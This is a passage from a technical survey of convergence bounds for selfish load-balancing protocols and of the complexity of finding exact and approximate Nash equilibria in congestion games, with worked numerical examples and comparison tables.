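Feuilloley, Hirvonen and Suomela (2015), in *Locally Optimal Load Balancing*, study how cooperating machines can reach the same states. If no machine starts with more than L tasks, their algorithms make neighbouring loads differ by at most 1 in a number of rounds that depends on L and on the largest number of neighbours any machine has, but not on the size of the network. For machines in a row, this takes on the order of L rounds. By contrast, the bounds for selfish protocols grow with the size of the network but only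 logarithmically with the number of tasks.

A percentage tolerance makes the possible imbalance larger, because it compounds from one machine to the next. With ε = 0.1 and large loads, each machine in a row may have 11% more load than the one before, so after ten steps the load can be 2.9 times as high. The definition alone therefore guarantees little about a large network. The convergence theorems guarantee more, because their proofs limit how far every load can be from the average.

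### How an eigenvalue sets the speed

For machines with speeds, Berenbrink and colleagues bound the progress in each round using a single path. It runs from the machine whose load is furthest from the average, at distance D, to a machine on the other side of the average. The path has no more links than the diameter, so at least one link has a gap of at least D divided by the diameter. They count only the progress on that link. Since Φ can be as large as n·D², this guarantees that Φ falls by a fraction of order 1/(n·Δ·diameter²) per round, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours of any machine.

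Adolphs and Berenbrink, in *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing with Weights and Speeds*, count the progress on all links together. They use the network's Laplacian matrix, which has the number of neighbours of each machine on its diagonal, −1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the largest number for which

Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² ≥ λ₂·Φ(x)

holds for all loads, where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours. A large λ₂ means that any imbalance in the network must show up as large gaps between neighbours, where tasks can react to it.

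On identical machines, each link with gap g accounts for a drop of order g²/Δ per round in the potential Φ. Φ therefore falls by a fraction of order λ₂/Δ each round, and reaching an approximate equilibrium takes on the order of (Δ/λ₂)·ln(m/n) rounds. For 1,024 machines, Δ/λ₂ is about 1 in a complete network, 5 in a hypercube, 415 in a square mesh and 53,000 in a ring. The ring is slowest because a large imbalance can consist of many tiny gaps, and tasks can move only one machine per round.

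The table compares the two analyses for identical machines, omitting constant factors. The columns for exact equilibria give the number of additional rounds needed after the first phase.

| Network | Approximate, path argument | Approximate, with λ₂ | Exact, path argument | Exact, with λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | n²·ln m | ln(m/n) | n⁶ | n² |
| Ring | n³·ln m | n²·ln(m/n) | n⁵ | n³ |
| Square mesh | n²·ln m | n·ln(m/n) | n⁴ | n² |
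| Hypercube | n·ln³n·ln m | ln n·ln(m/n) | n³·ln⁵n | n·ln²n |

The comparison slightly overstates the newer analysis's improvement. The path argument was designed for machines with speeds, and Berenbrink and colleagues also have a theorem for identical machines in the 2014 journal version, which uses λ₂ and gives the same powers of n as the newer columns. Adolphs and Berenbrink's clear advance is extending the eigenvalue method to different speeds and weights. The newer bounds are also not always the best possible, since Hajirasouliha's n·log n is well below n² on a complete network.

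The exact phase takes longer because the eigenvalue argument stops working when Φ is small. Links with a gap of 1 contribute to the sum of squares, but no task gains by crossing them. In the theorem for identical machines, Φ shrinks by a fixed fraction only until it reaches 2E/λ₂, where E is the number of links. Below that level, each round outside equilibrium lowers Φ by at least 1/(18Δ) on average, which gives at most 36·E·Δ/λ₂ further rounds. For ten machines, this bound is about 1,460 rounds in a complete network and 1,890 in a ring.

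### The number of tasks determines ε

In Chien and Sinclair's theorem, the user chooses the tolerance ε, and the number of moves grows as ε shrinks. In the network theorems, ε does not appear in the protocol or in the number of rounds. The first phase ends at a level of Φ that depends on the network and the speeds, and comparing the remaining imbalance with the average load then gives the tolerance.

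Suppose every load is within D of the average load A. The best conceivable move is from a machine with load A + D to one with load A − D, and it saves at most the fraction 2D/(A + D). If A is δ times D, this fraction is

ε = 2/(1 + δ).

The average load is m/S, where S is the sum of all speeds. Adolphs and Berenbrink guarantee this ε if

m ≥ 8·δ·s_max·S·n²

for some δ above 1, which amounts to allowing D = 8·s_max·n². For ten identical machines, the condition is m ≥ 8,000·δ. A tolerance of 10% needs δ = 19 and therefore 152,000 tasks. The average load is then 15,200, the loads lie between 14,400 and 16,000, and a move from the highest to the lowest saves 10%.

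| Tolerance ε | δ | Tasks needed, 10 machines | Tasks needed, 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 24,000 | 24 million |
| 0.1 | 19 | 152,000 | 152 million |
| 0.01 | 199 | 1.6 million | 1.6 billion |

With 10,000 tasks on ten machines, δ is 1.25 and the guaranteed ε is 0.89, so a task might still be able to cut its load by up to 89%. With fewer than 8,000 tasks, the theorem gives no guarantee. Waiting longer improves the guarantee only through the bound for exact equilibria, which holds for any number of tasks.

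These numbers are so high partly because one condition has to cover every network with n machines. For a particular network, the level 2E/λ₂ gives much lower numbers. In a complete network of ten identical machines, this level is 9. If two loads differ by g, Φ is at least g²/2, so at this level no two loads differ by more than 4 and no move saves more than 3. That saving is at most 10% once the highest load is at least 30, so 300 tasks are enough. In a ring of ten machines, the level is about 52, the loads differ by at most 10, and 900 tasks are enough. In both networks, a tolerance ten times smaller still needs ten times as many tasks.

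The paper by Berenbrink and colleagues has the same structure, but its introduction and theorems give different formulas. For machines with speeds, ε is 2/(1 + δ) in the introduction and 1/(1 + δ) in the theorem, which is 10% versus 5% when δ = 19. The proof bounds each load's distance from the average, so the calculation above applies and supports the introduction's formula. For identical machines, the introduction requires m > δ·n⁴ and the theorem m > δ·n⁵. The introduction's condition is sufficient because the proof keeps every load within n³ of the average. For ten machines and ε = 0.1, that condition requires more than 190,000 tasks, while the theorem's requires more than 1.9 million.

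### Different speeds

Speeds raise both the number of rounds and the number of tasks. With speeds scaled so that the lowest is 1, Adolphs and Berenbrink's bound for an approximate equilibrium is of order

(Δ/λ₂)·s_max²·ln(m/n).

One factor of s_max comes from the damping. The other arises because the potential weights a machine's deviation by its speed, while the gaps between neighbours are unweighted. If five of ten machines have speed 1 and five have speed 10, S is 55. The bound on the number of rounds is then 100 times as high as for identical machines, and a tolerance of 10% requires 8.4 million tasks instead of 152,000.

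An exact equilibrium depends on speeds much more strongly. If all speeds are multiples of a common factor g, the further rounds are of order

(n·Δ²/λ₂)·s_max⁴/g².

For speeds of 1 and 1.01, the factor 1/g² is 10,000. Closer speeds allow smaller gains, so the protocol has to damp its moves enough to keep chance from outweighing those gains. The bound for approximate equilibria does not contain g. Hajirasouliha finds a similar effect on complete networks when each machine has its own increasing cost function. The bound for exact equilibria there depends on the steepest slope of any cost function and the smallest possible relative gain from an improving move.

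Hoefer and Sauerwald (2013), in *Threshold Load Balancing in Networks*, object that bounds of this kind grow with the numerical value of the speeds, and that tasks need to know the load of another machine before they move. In their protocol, each machine has a threshold, and tasks on a machine above its threshold move to random neighbours without checking the load there. If the machine selects which tasks leave, the expected time until all loads are within their thresholds is of order H·log m, where H is the longest average time a random walk takes to get from one machine to another. If the tasks decide for themselves, a similar bound holds for approximate balance, and complete balance takes longer by a factor polynomial in n.

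The thresholds already account for the machine speeds, so the speeds do not appear in these bounds. But the protocol is designed to reach a different kind of state, because a threshold only sets a maximum load. With 400 tasks on four identical machines and a threshold of 110, loads of 110, 110, 110 and 70 satisfy every task. In the ordinary game, a task on the first machine could cut its load by 35% by moving to the last. The thresholds also have to be high enough for all tasks to fit, so whoever sets them needs a good estimate of the average load.

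### Different weights

When tasks have different weights, a machine's load does not determine how many of its tasks would gain by moving. Hajirasouliha illustrates this with two games on two machines. In the first, two tasks of weight 1 share a machine with a task of weight 100, and another task of weight 100 is alone on the second machine. In the second, 202 tasks of weight 1 are split 102 to 100. The loads are 102 and 100 in both games, and one light task should move. Only two tasks would gain by moving in the first game, but all 102 tasks on the fuller machine would in the second. If light tasks choose their probability of moving from the two loads alone, they must use the same probability in both games. With a probability of about 1/100, the first game takes many rounds, and with a probability of 1/2, about 51 tasks move in the second.

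Berenbrink and colleagues let each task of weight w move only if the gap between the two machines' loads exceeds w, and set α to four times the largest weight, w_max. Their process reaches an exact equilibrium on any network of identical machines, but the bound on the number of rounds is of order Δ·W³·w_max, where W is the total weight. The bound assumes that the process is always in the worst situation, in which only one light task can move. For 400 tasks of weight 1 on four fully linked machines, the bound with the proof's constants is 1.5 billion rounds, while the theorem for equal tasks gives a bound of about 1,000. The theorem for weighted tasks gives no smaller bound for reaching an approximate equilibrium.

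Adolphs and Berenbrink avoid the problem by giving up exactness. Their condition treats every task as if it had the largest weight, scaled to 1, so it gives the same answer for every task on a machine about whether to move to a neighbour, though light tasks miss some gains. The guarantee has the same form as for equal tasks, with ε = 2/(1 + δ), but W replaces m in the condition on size. Because of the scaling, one heavy task can greatly increase the number of tasks needed. For ten identical machines and ε = 0.1, the total weight has to be 152,000 times the largest weight. If one task weighs 100 and all others weigh 1, about 15 million of the light ones are needed.

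Hajirasouliha's thesis uses a stricter kind of approximation for complete networks, in which the tolerance is a fraction ρ of the task's own weight. A state qualifies if

xᵢ < xⱼ + (1 + ρ)·w

for every task of weight w on machine i and every other machine j, so that no task can save as much as ρ·w. Since w is at most xᵢ, every such state is also an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = ρ, and usually with a far smaller ε. A task of weight 2 on a machine with load 1,000 may save 100 under a percentage tolerance of 0.1, but less than 0.2 under this one. Berenbrink, Friedetzky and colleagues (2007), in *Convergence to Equilibria in Distributed, Selfish Reallocation Processes with Weighted Tasks*, published these results as a conference paper.

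The expected time is at most of order m·n·w_max³/ρ², and in some cases it is at least of order m·w_max/ρ. Suppose each of four machines has 99 tasks of weight 10, and the machines also have 2, 1, 1 and 0 tasks of weight 1, respectively. Only the two light tasks on the first machine can gain by moving, and either would lower its load from 992 to 991 by moving to the last machine. With ρ = 0.5, each picks that machine with probability 1/4 and then moves with probability (ρ/8)·(2/992), so it takes about 16,000 rounds on average for one of them to move.

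Almost all of the upper bound comes from such endings. Hajirasouliha shows that Φ first shrinks by a fixed fraction per round, reaching about 4n·w_max² within 64·ln m/ρ² rounds. For a million tasks and ρ = 1, that is about 880 rounds. By then, with probability at least 0.9, no two loads differ by more than about 9√n·w_max. For ten machines this is 28 times the largest weight, so if the average load is at least 283 times that weight, the state already passes a percentage test with ε = 0.1. The factor m·n·w_max³ therefore comes from requiring the stricter definition, and with it the exact equilibria that follow when the weights are whole numbers and ρ is 1/w_max.

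| Tasks | Machines | Network | Kind of equilibrium | Expected rounds, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Different speeds | Any | ε-Nash, ε set by m | (Δ/λ₂)·s_max²·ln(m/n) |
| Equal | Different speeds | Any | Exact | A further (n·Δ²/λ₂)·s_max⁴/g² |
| Weighted | Different speeds | Any | ε-Nash only, ε set by W | As for equal tasks |
| Weighted, whole numbers | Identical | Any | Exact | Δ·W³·w_max |
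| Weighted | Identical | Complete | Saving below ρ·w | m·n·w_max³/ρ² |
| Weighted, whole numbers | Identical | Complete | Exact | m·n·w_max⁵ |

Berenbrink and colleagues left open how to handle machine speeds and task weights together. Adolphs and Berenbrink settle this for approximate equilibria when the total weight is large, but give no corresponding bound for exact equilibria.

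## When approximation saves time and when it does not

Concurrent protocols spend most of their proven running time on the last few moves, so stopping at an approximate equilibrium can save nearly all of that time. When tasks move one at a time, the last moves take no longer than the others, and stopping early saves little time if the tasks are equal. In congestion games where players use several resources at once, accepting an approximate equilibrium can shorten an exponentially long process to a manageable one, or it can make no difference.

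### Equal tasks moving one at a time

On identical machines, equal tasks that make best moves reach an exact equilibrium in at most m moves, so a tolerance can save at most m moves. In the example state, a tolerance of 10% saves five of the ten moves.

Exact equilibria are also easy to reach when machines have different speeds, or any other costs that rise with load. A task's cost depends only on its machine and that machine's load, so there are at most mn different costs. We can rank these costs in increasing order, giving equal costs the same rank, and replace each cost by its rank. A move that lowers a task's cost also lowers its rank. Rosenthal's potential, calculated from the ranks, is at most m·mn = m²n, and each improving move lowers it by at least 1, so every sequence of improving moves ends within m²n moves.

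Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, prove a polynomial bound on the number of best moves for a wider class of games, in which each player's choices are the bases of a matroid. Choosing a single machine is the simplest case. In these games, a player can get from one choice to a better one by exchanging resources one at a time.

The ranking argument fails when a player's cost is a sum over several resources. Suppose the possible costs are 1, 4, 5 and 100, ranked 1 to 4. A route with costs 4 and 5 has a total cost of 9, while one with costs 1 and 100 has a total cost of 101, but the ranks add up to 5 for both.

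For 400 equal tasks on four machines with whole-number speeds from 1 to 100, the different arguments give the following upper bounds.

| Target | Who moves | Most moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium | Any order, counting the smallest possible saving per move | 802 million |
| Exact equilibrium | Any order, using the ranking of costs | 640,000 |
| Exact equilibrium | An order chosen by a controller | 1,600 |
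| No task can save more than 1 unit | Any order of moves that save more than 1 | 80,200 |
| ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.1 | Largest relative saving first | 24,000 |

The figures of 802 million and 80,200 come from a potential argument by Even-Dar and colleagues. With whole-number speeds, a move may save as little as one over the square of the highest speed, so their general bound for exact equilibria is large. The figure of 24,000 follows from Chien and Sinclair's theorem.

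The bound of 1,600 is mn. Even-Dar and colleagues move tasks in rounds, each starting with one dissatisfied task. If its arrival makes a task on the new machine dissatisfied, that task moves next, and so on down a chain of machines. A second chain of moves fills the gap that the original task left. No machine appears twice, so the two chains take at most n moves together. At the end of each round, at least one more task is satisfied and no previously satisfied task is dissatisfied, so m rounds are enough. This also works if each task can use only some of the machines.

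So for equal tasks, a good order of moves saves more than a tolerance does, at least as far as the proven bounds go.

### Weighted tasks: the order of moves

The order of moves matters even more when tasks have different weights. Suppose six tasks with weights 9, 9, 3, 3, 1 and 1 all start on one of two identical machines. If the heaviest dissatisfied task always moves next, one task of each weight moves, and both loads are 13 after three moves.

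If the lightest dissatisfied task always moves, all four light tasks move first, followed by a task of weight 9. The machine they moved to is now fuller, so three of the light tasks go back, and one of these then moves again. The loads again end at 13 and 13, but after nine moves. With a tolerance of 10%, the process stops after four moves with loads of 18 and 8, because the next task to move would reduce the load on its machine only from 18 to 17.

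Even-Dar and colleagues prove that on identical machines, moving the heaviest dissatisfied task first reaches a Nash equilibrium in at most m best moves. A task that makes its best move joins the machine with the lowest load. If a task of the same or lower weight later joins the same machine, that machine must again have had the lowest load, so the earlier task still cannot gain by leaving. Only the arrival of a heavier task can make it move again. This never happens when the heaviest tasks go first, so each of the m tasks moves at most once.

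If dissatisfied tasks wait in a queue, the process takes at most m(m + 1)/2 moves, and the same bound holds on average if the controller picks among them at random. The worst case for a queue does grow quadratically, since Even-Dar and colleagues construct cases with two machines and pairs of tasks like those above that take m²/4 moves.

With more machines, moving the lightest task first can take exponentially many moves. The construction uses n − 1 classes of tasks, where a single task outweighs all tasks in lighter classes together. The lighter tasks gather on whichever machine has the fewest heavy tasks. Each time the heavy tasks have filled another layer of machines, the lighter ones have to spread out all over again, and every class multiplies the number of moves made by the classes below it. For m tasks, the process takes at least

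(m/(n − 1))^(n−1) / (2·(n − 1)!)

moves. With 1,000 tasks on 11 machines, this is about 14 trillion, compared with at most 1,000 when the heaviest task goes first.

Such long sequences require extreme weights. In this example, the heaviest tasks weigh about 10¹⁸ times as much as the lightest. If the weights are whole numbers with sum W, any order of best moves ends within W + m moves. With only K different weights, the bound is of order (m/K + 1)^K, which is of order m² for two weights.

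For an absolute tolerance δ, Even-Dar and colleagues prove a bound of order W²/δ on the number of moves, which holds for any order of moves and even when machines have different speeds. The long sequences above are consistent with this bound because W is extremely large in them.

Less is known when each task has its own running time on each machine. For whole-number running times, the upper bound on convergence is 4^W/2 moves, where W is the sum of the tasks' longest running times. Even-Dar and colleagues give no better bound for approximate equilibria.

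### Symmetric games: a large saving

The largest proven savings are in games where finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete. PLS (polynomial local search) is a class of problems in which each solution has a value and neighbouring solutions, and the goal is to find a solution with no neighbour of lower value. There must be a polynomial-time algorithm that takes any solution and either finds a neighbour of lower value or confirms that there is none. In a congestion game, the solutions are the states, neighbouring states differ in one player's choice, and the value is Rosenthal's potential.

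A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if it is as hard as any other problem in the class, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete by turning a logic problem into a game. In the logic problem, each variable is true or false, and each clause has a weight and contains three variables. A clause is satisfied unless all three have the same value. The goal is to find an assignment where changing any single variable would not increase the total weight of the satisfied clauses.

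In the game, each variable is a player, and each clause has one resource for "true" and one for "false". A player who chooses "true" uses the "true" resources of all clauses that contain the variable. A resource has cost zero with one or two users and cost equal to the clause's weight with three. A player's cost is therefore the total weight of the unsatisfied clauses that contain the variable, and the equilibria are exactly the solutions of the puzzle.

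The reduction also preserves the length of paths, so from some states every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long, whether or not PLS-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time.

Chien and Sinclair's hard game with bounded jumps is adapted from this one. Its players reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within about 2.2·m/ε moves, which is about 220,000 for m = 100 players and ε = 0.001. Chien and Sinclair add each clause's weight as a constant to the cost of its resource. To make the game symmetric, they also give each player a special resource that costs D for one user and 2D for more, where D is more than twice the largest total weight the clauses could have.

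With a coarse tolerance, the approximate equilibria of this game give no information about the puzzle. If each player has a special resource to themselves, a player whose clauses have total weight S has cost at most D + 2S and can reduce it by at most S. Since D is more than 2S, the reduction is always below 25%, so every such state is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.25, whatever values the variables have. Smaller tolerances are more demanding, and the time bound grows only in proportion to 1/ε. But clause weights can be exponentially large, so telling an exact equilibrium from an approximate one may require an exponentially small ε, which makes the bound exponential too.

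### General games: no saving for any factor

Approximation no longer saves time when players have different choices and costs can be arbitrary. Skopalik and Vöcking proved in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (2008) that finding an approximate equilibrium is then PLS-complete for every factor F computable in polynomial time, where players move only if they can divide their cost by at least F = 1/(1 − ε). Even with F = 1,000, where players move only to cut their cost by at least 99.9%, the problem is as hard as finding an exact equilibrium.

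Their games with bounded jumps but exponentially long sequences of moves show why Chien and Sinclair's theorem needs its symmetry condition.

The result is compatible with an algorithm by Orlin, Punnen and Schulz that finds approximate solutions to every problem in PLS, because that algorithm approximates the potential rather than each player's cost. Suppose the potential is 1,000,000 and one player could cut their cost from 100 to 1. The move would lower the potential by 0.0099%, so the state can count as nearly optimal even though the player could reduce their cost by 99%.

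*Inapproximability of Congestion Games* (Skopalik and Vöcking, 2007) outlines the original proof, in which players simulate a circuit. Some players represent the input bits, others represent the logic gates, and "clock" players count down from a high value. As they count, they trigger changes in the input bits that improve the circuit's output, and the clock can stop only at a local optimum. The clock is necessary because the cost differences shrink from one gate to the next, so the output players cannot influence the input players directly.

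### A shorter proof with lexicographic costs

Scheder and Tantow gave a much shorter proof in 2025. They start from a formula whose clauses contain at most four variables or negated variables. Clause j has weight 2^j, so it outweighs all lighter clauses together. Such weights are called lexicographic because the heaviest clause that only one of two assignments satisfies decides which assignment is better, just as the first differing letter decides the order of two words in a dictionary. The hard part of the paper is proving that finding a local optimum for these formulas is PLS-complete.

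The step from formulas to games is short:

1. Each variable is a player with two choices, true and false. Each clause is a resource.
2. A player uses the resources of the clauses that their choice fails to satisfy. A clause is unsatisfied exactly when all its variables use its resource.
3. The resource of clause j costs (1 + F)^j if the clause is unsatisfied and 0 otherwise.
4. Suppose changing one variable improves the assignment, and let j be the heaviest clause affected. The player pays at least (1 + F)^j before the change. Afterwards, they pay at most the sum of all lighter clauses, which is less than (1 + F)^j/F.

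The player therefore reduces their cost by a factor of more than F. Any state in which no player can do this is a local optimum of the formula, so finding even a very rough equilibrium solves the hard problem.

With F = 2, for example, the clause costs are 1, 3, 9 and 27. A player who satisfies the clause of cost 27 may violate all three lighter clauses, but these cost only 13 in total, which is less than half of 27. This argument fails for ordinary weights, because an improving change might replace a cost of 3 by a cost of 2. Raising all ordinary weights to a higher power would widen the gaps but could change which assignments are better, whereas lexicographic weights can be spread out without changing any comparison.

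The new proof also uses simpler hard games. Each player has only two choices, whereas in the earlier reductions the number of choices grew with the size of the game, and no resource has more than four users. The result extends to exponential costs and to polynomial costs with positive coefficients, although the appendix to an earlier paper had already covered the polynomials.

The degree of these polynomials has to grow with the game, because the proof uses costs of the form x^d with d at least 5·ln(F + 1) times the number of clauses. With 100 clauses and F = 2, the degree is at least about 550, so the theorem does not cover linear or quadratic costs.

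The hard games also depend on very precise costs. With 100 clauses and F = 2, the lightest clause costs about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ times as much as the heaviest, and any realistic uncertainty would hide differences that small. Giannakopoulos, who proved the polynomial bound for costs with random noise, calls such instances fragile for this reason.

### Constant factors for polynomial costs

Approximation can save time when costs have a low, fixed degree. In *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, Caragiannis, Fanelli, Gravin and Skopalik showed how to efficiently find an approximate equilibrium with a factor slightly above 2 when costs are linear, even if players have different choices. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking had already shown that finding an exact equilibrium with linear costs is PLS-complete.

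The algorithm works as follows:

1. It calculates what each player would pay if they were alone in the game, and sorts the players into blocks by this cost. With 100 players and linear costs, the cost range of each block spans a factor of at least 40,000.
2. Each player starts with the choice that would be best if they were alone.
3. In each phase, players in the most expensive remaining block make only moves that cut their cost by a factor slightly above 2. Players in the next block may make almost any improving move.
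4. When no such moves remain, the more expensive block stays put for good, and the next phase begins.

At the end of a phase, the players in the next block are almost at an exact equilibrium among themselves. With linear costs, their potential is at most about twice its minimum. In the following phase, these players may move only if they can roughly halve their costs, and too little potential is left for many such moves. Later moves by these players and by lower-cost players hardly affect the blocks that have already settled. The final approximation factor is slightly more than the worst ratio between the potential at a nearly exact equilibrium and the minimum potential.

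The number of moves is at most of order m^(3d+3), where m is the number of players and d is the degree of the costs. The exponent is slightly larger for a more precise result. For linear costs the bound is at least m⁶, or 10¹² for 100 players. Like Chien and Sinclair's bound, it does not depend on the number of resources or choices.

*Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* keeps the phases but has players respond to modified costs. The modified costs steer each block closer to the minimum of the potential, which lowers the factor. These are the lowest known factors for equal players:

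| Degree of the costs | Earlier factor | Factor since 2020 | Saving a player may still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.61 | 38% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.35 | 70% |
| 3 | 20 | 8.60 | 88% |
| 4 | 111 | 27.46 | 96% |
| 5 | 571 | 98.14 | 99% |

Each factor may be larger by an arbitrarily small amount. For degrees above 2, the guarantees are weak for an individual player, who may still be able to avoid most of their cost. The algorithm's inventors doubted that a factor close to 1 is achievable for linear costs, but no hardness result rules it out.

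The coefficients have to be nonnegative. A cost of 1,000x − 999 is linear, but it rises from 1 for one user to 1,001 for two. With such negative offsets, finding an approximate equilibrium is again PLS-complete for every approximation factor.

### Players with different weights

If players in a congestion game have different weights and costs are quadratic or steeper, an exact equilibrium may not exist, and improving moves can cycle. Approximation is then needed to guarantee any equilibrium. *On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies* (Caragiannis and Fanelli, 2019) proves that an equilibrium with factor d always exists for costs of degree d, and that players reach one if they make only moves that cut their costs by more than this factor. It does not bound the number of moves. *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted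 Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2020) shows that some games have no equilibrium with a factor below √d, ignoring logarithmic terms.

*Computing approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2019) extends the phase algorithm to weighted players by replacing the game with a similar one that has a potential. For two players with weights a and b, for example, the square of the load is a² + 2ab + b², which the new game replaces with 2a² + 2ab + 2b². The new costs are at most d! times the original ones, so an equilibrium of the new game is an approximate equilibrium of the original.

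For linear costs, no replacement is needed, and the factor is (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.62, plus an arbitrarily small amount. For degree d, the factor is d^(2d+o(d)), where o(d) is a term that becomes negligible compared with d. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games via Best-Responses* (2018) reduces this to d^(d+o(d)) and uses only best moves in the original game. Both factors are far above d, so much better equilibria exist than these algorithms guarantee, but they may be hard to find.

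### Computing an equilibrium and reaching one

An algorithm that finds an equilibrium does not show that selfish players would reach it. For weighted tasks on identical machines, an operator can produce an equilibrium by placing the tasks from heaviest to lightest, each on the machine that is least loaded at the time. If the last task placed on a machine has weight v, that machine's load exceeds any other machine's by at most v. All its tasks weigh at least v, so none of them gains by moving. This takes one placement per task, whereas selfish tasks that move lightest first may need trillions of moves.

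Fabrikant and colleagues compute an exact equilibrium for m players who all travel between the same two points of a network. They replace each link with m parallel links, each for one player, with delays equal to the original link's delay for 1, 2, …, m users. The routing of m players with the least total delay in this new network minimizes Rosenthal's potential, and standard algorithms find it quickly. Chien and Sinclair point out that the speed of this computation does not show how quickly players converge by themselves.

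With linear costs, every move in the original phase algorithm lowers the cost of the player making it, but a coordinator has to choose the starting state, work out the blocks and hold back players who could still save almost half their costs. In the 2020 version, players also respond to costs that differ from their own, so selfish players would follow it only if, for example, an operator charged matching tolls. The algorithm for weighted players can start from any state, but it still needs a coordinator.

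Chien and Sinclair's theorem describes selfish players more closely, because it lets them move in almost any order as long as everyone gets regular turns. Where no such theorem applies, players may still reach a low total cost quickly, but they may not be near an equilibrium.

The table compares the main settings. A player may still be able to reduce their cost by up to a factor of F, and φ measures how concentrated the random noise is.

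| Setting | Exact equilibrium | Approximate equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tasks, identical machines, best moves one at a time | At most m moves | At most m moves |
| Equal tasks, any increasing costs, improving moves in any order | At most m²n moves | At most m²n moves |
| Weighted tasks, identical machines, heaviest first | At most m best moves | At most m best moves |
| Weighted tasks, identical machines, lightest first | Can be exponential in n | Order W²/δ moves for an absolute tolerance δ |
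| Equal tasks, identical machines, all may move at once, m > n³ | Order log log m + n⁴ rounds | Order log log m rounds |
| Symmetric congestion games with bounded jumps | PLS-complete, and can take exponentially many moves | At most (mα/ε)·ln(mC) moves |
| Congestion games with polynomial costs of fixed degree | PLS-complete | Polynomially many coordinated moves, with F just above 1.61 for linear costs |
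| General congestion games | PLS-complete | PLS-complete for every F |
| General congestion games with random noise in the costs | Polynomial on average for a restricted class | Order φ·m²n³/ε moves on average, up to logarithmic factors |
| Weighted players, polynomial costs of fixed degree d ≥ 2 | May not exist | Computable in polynomial time with F = d^(d+o(d)) |
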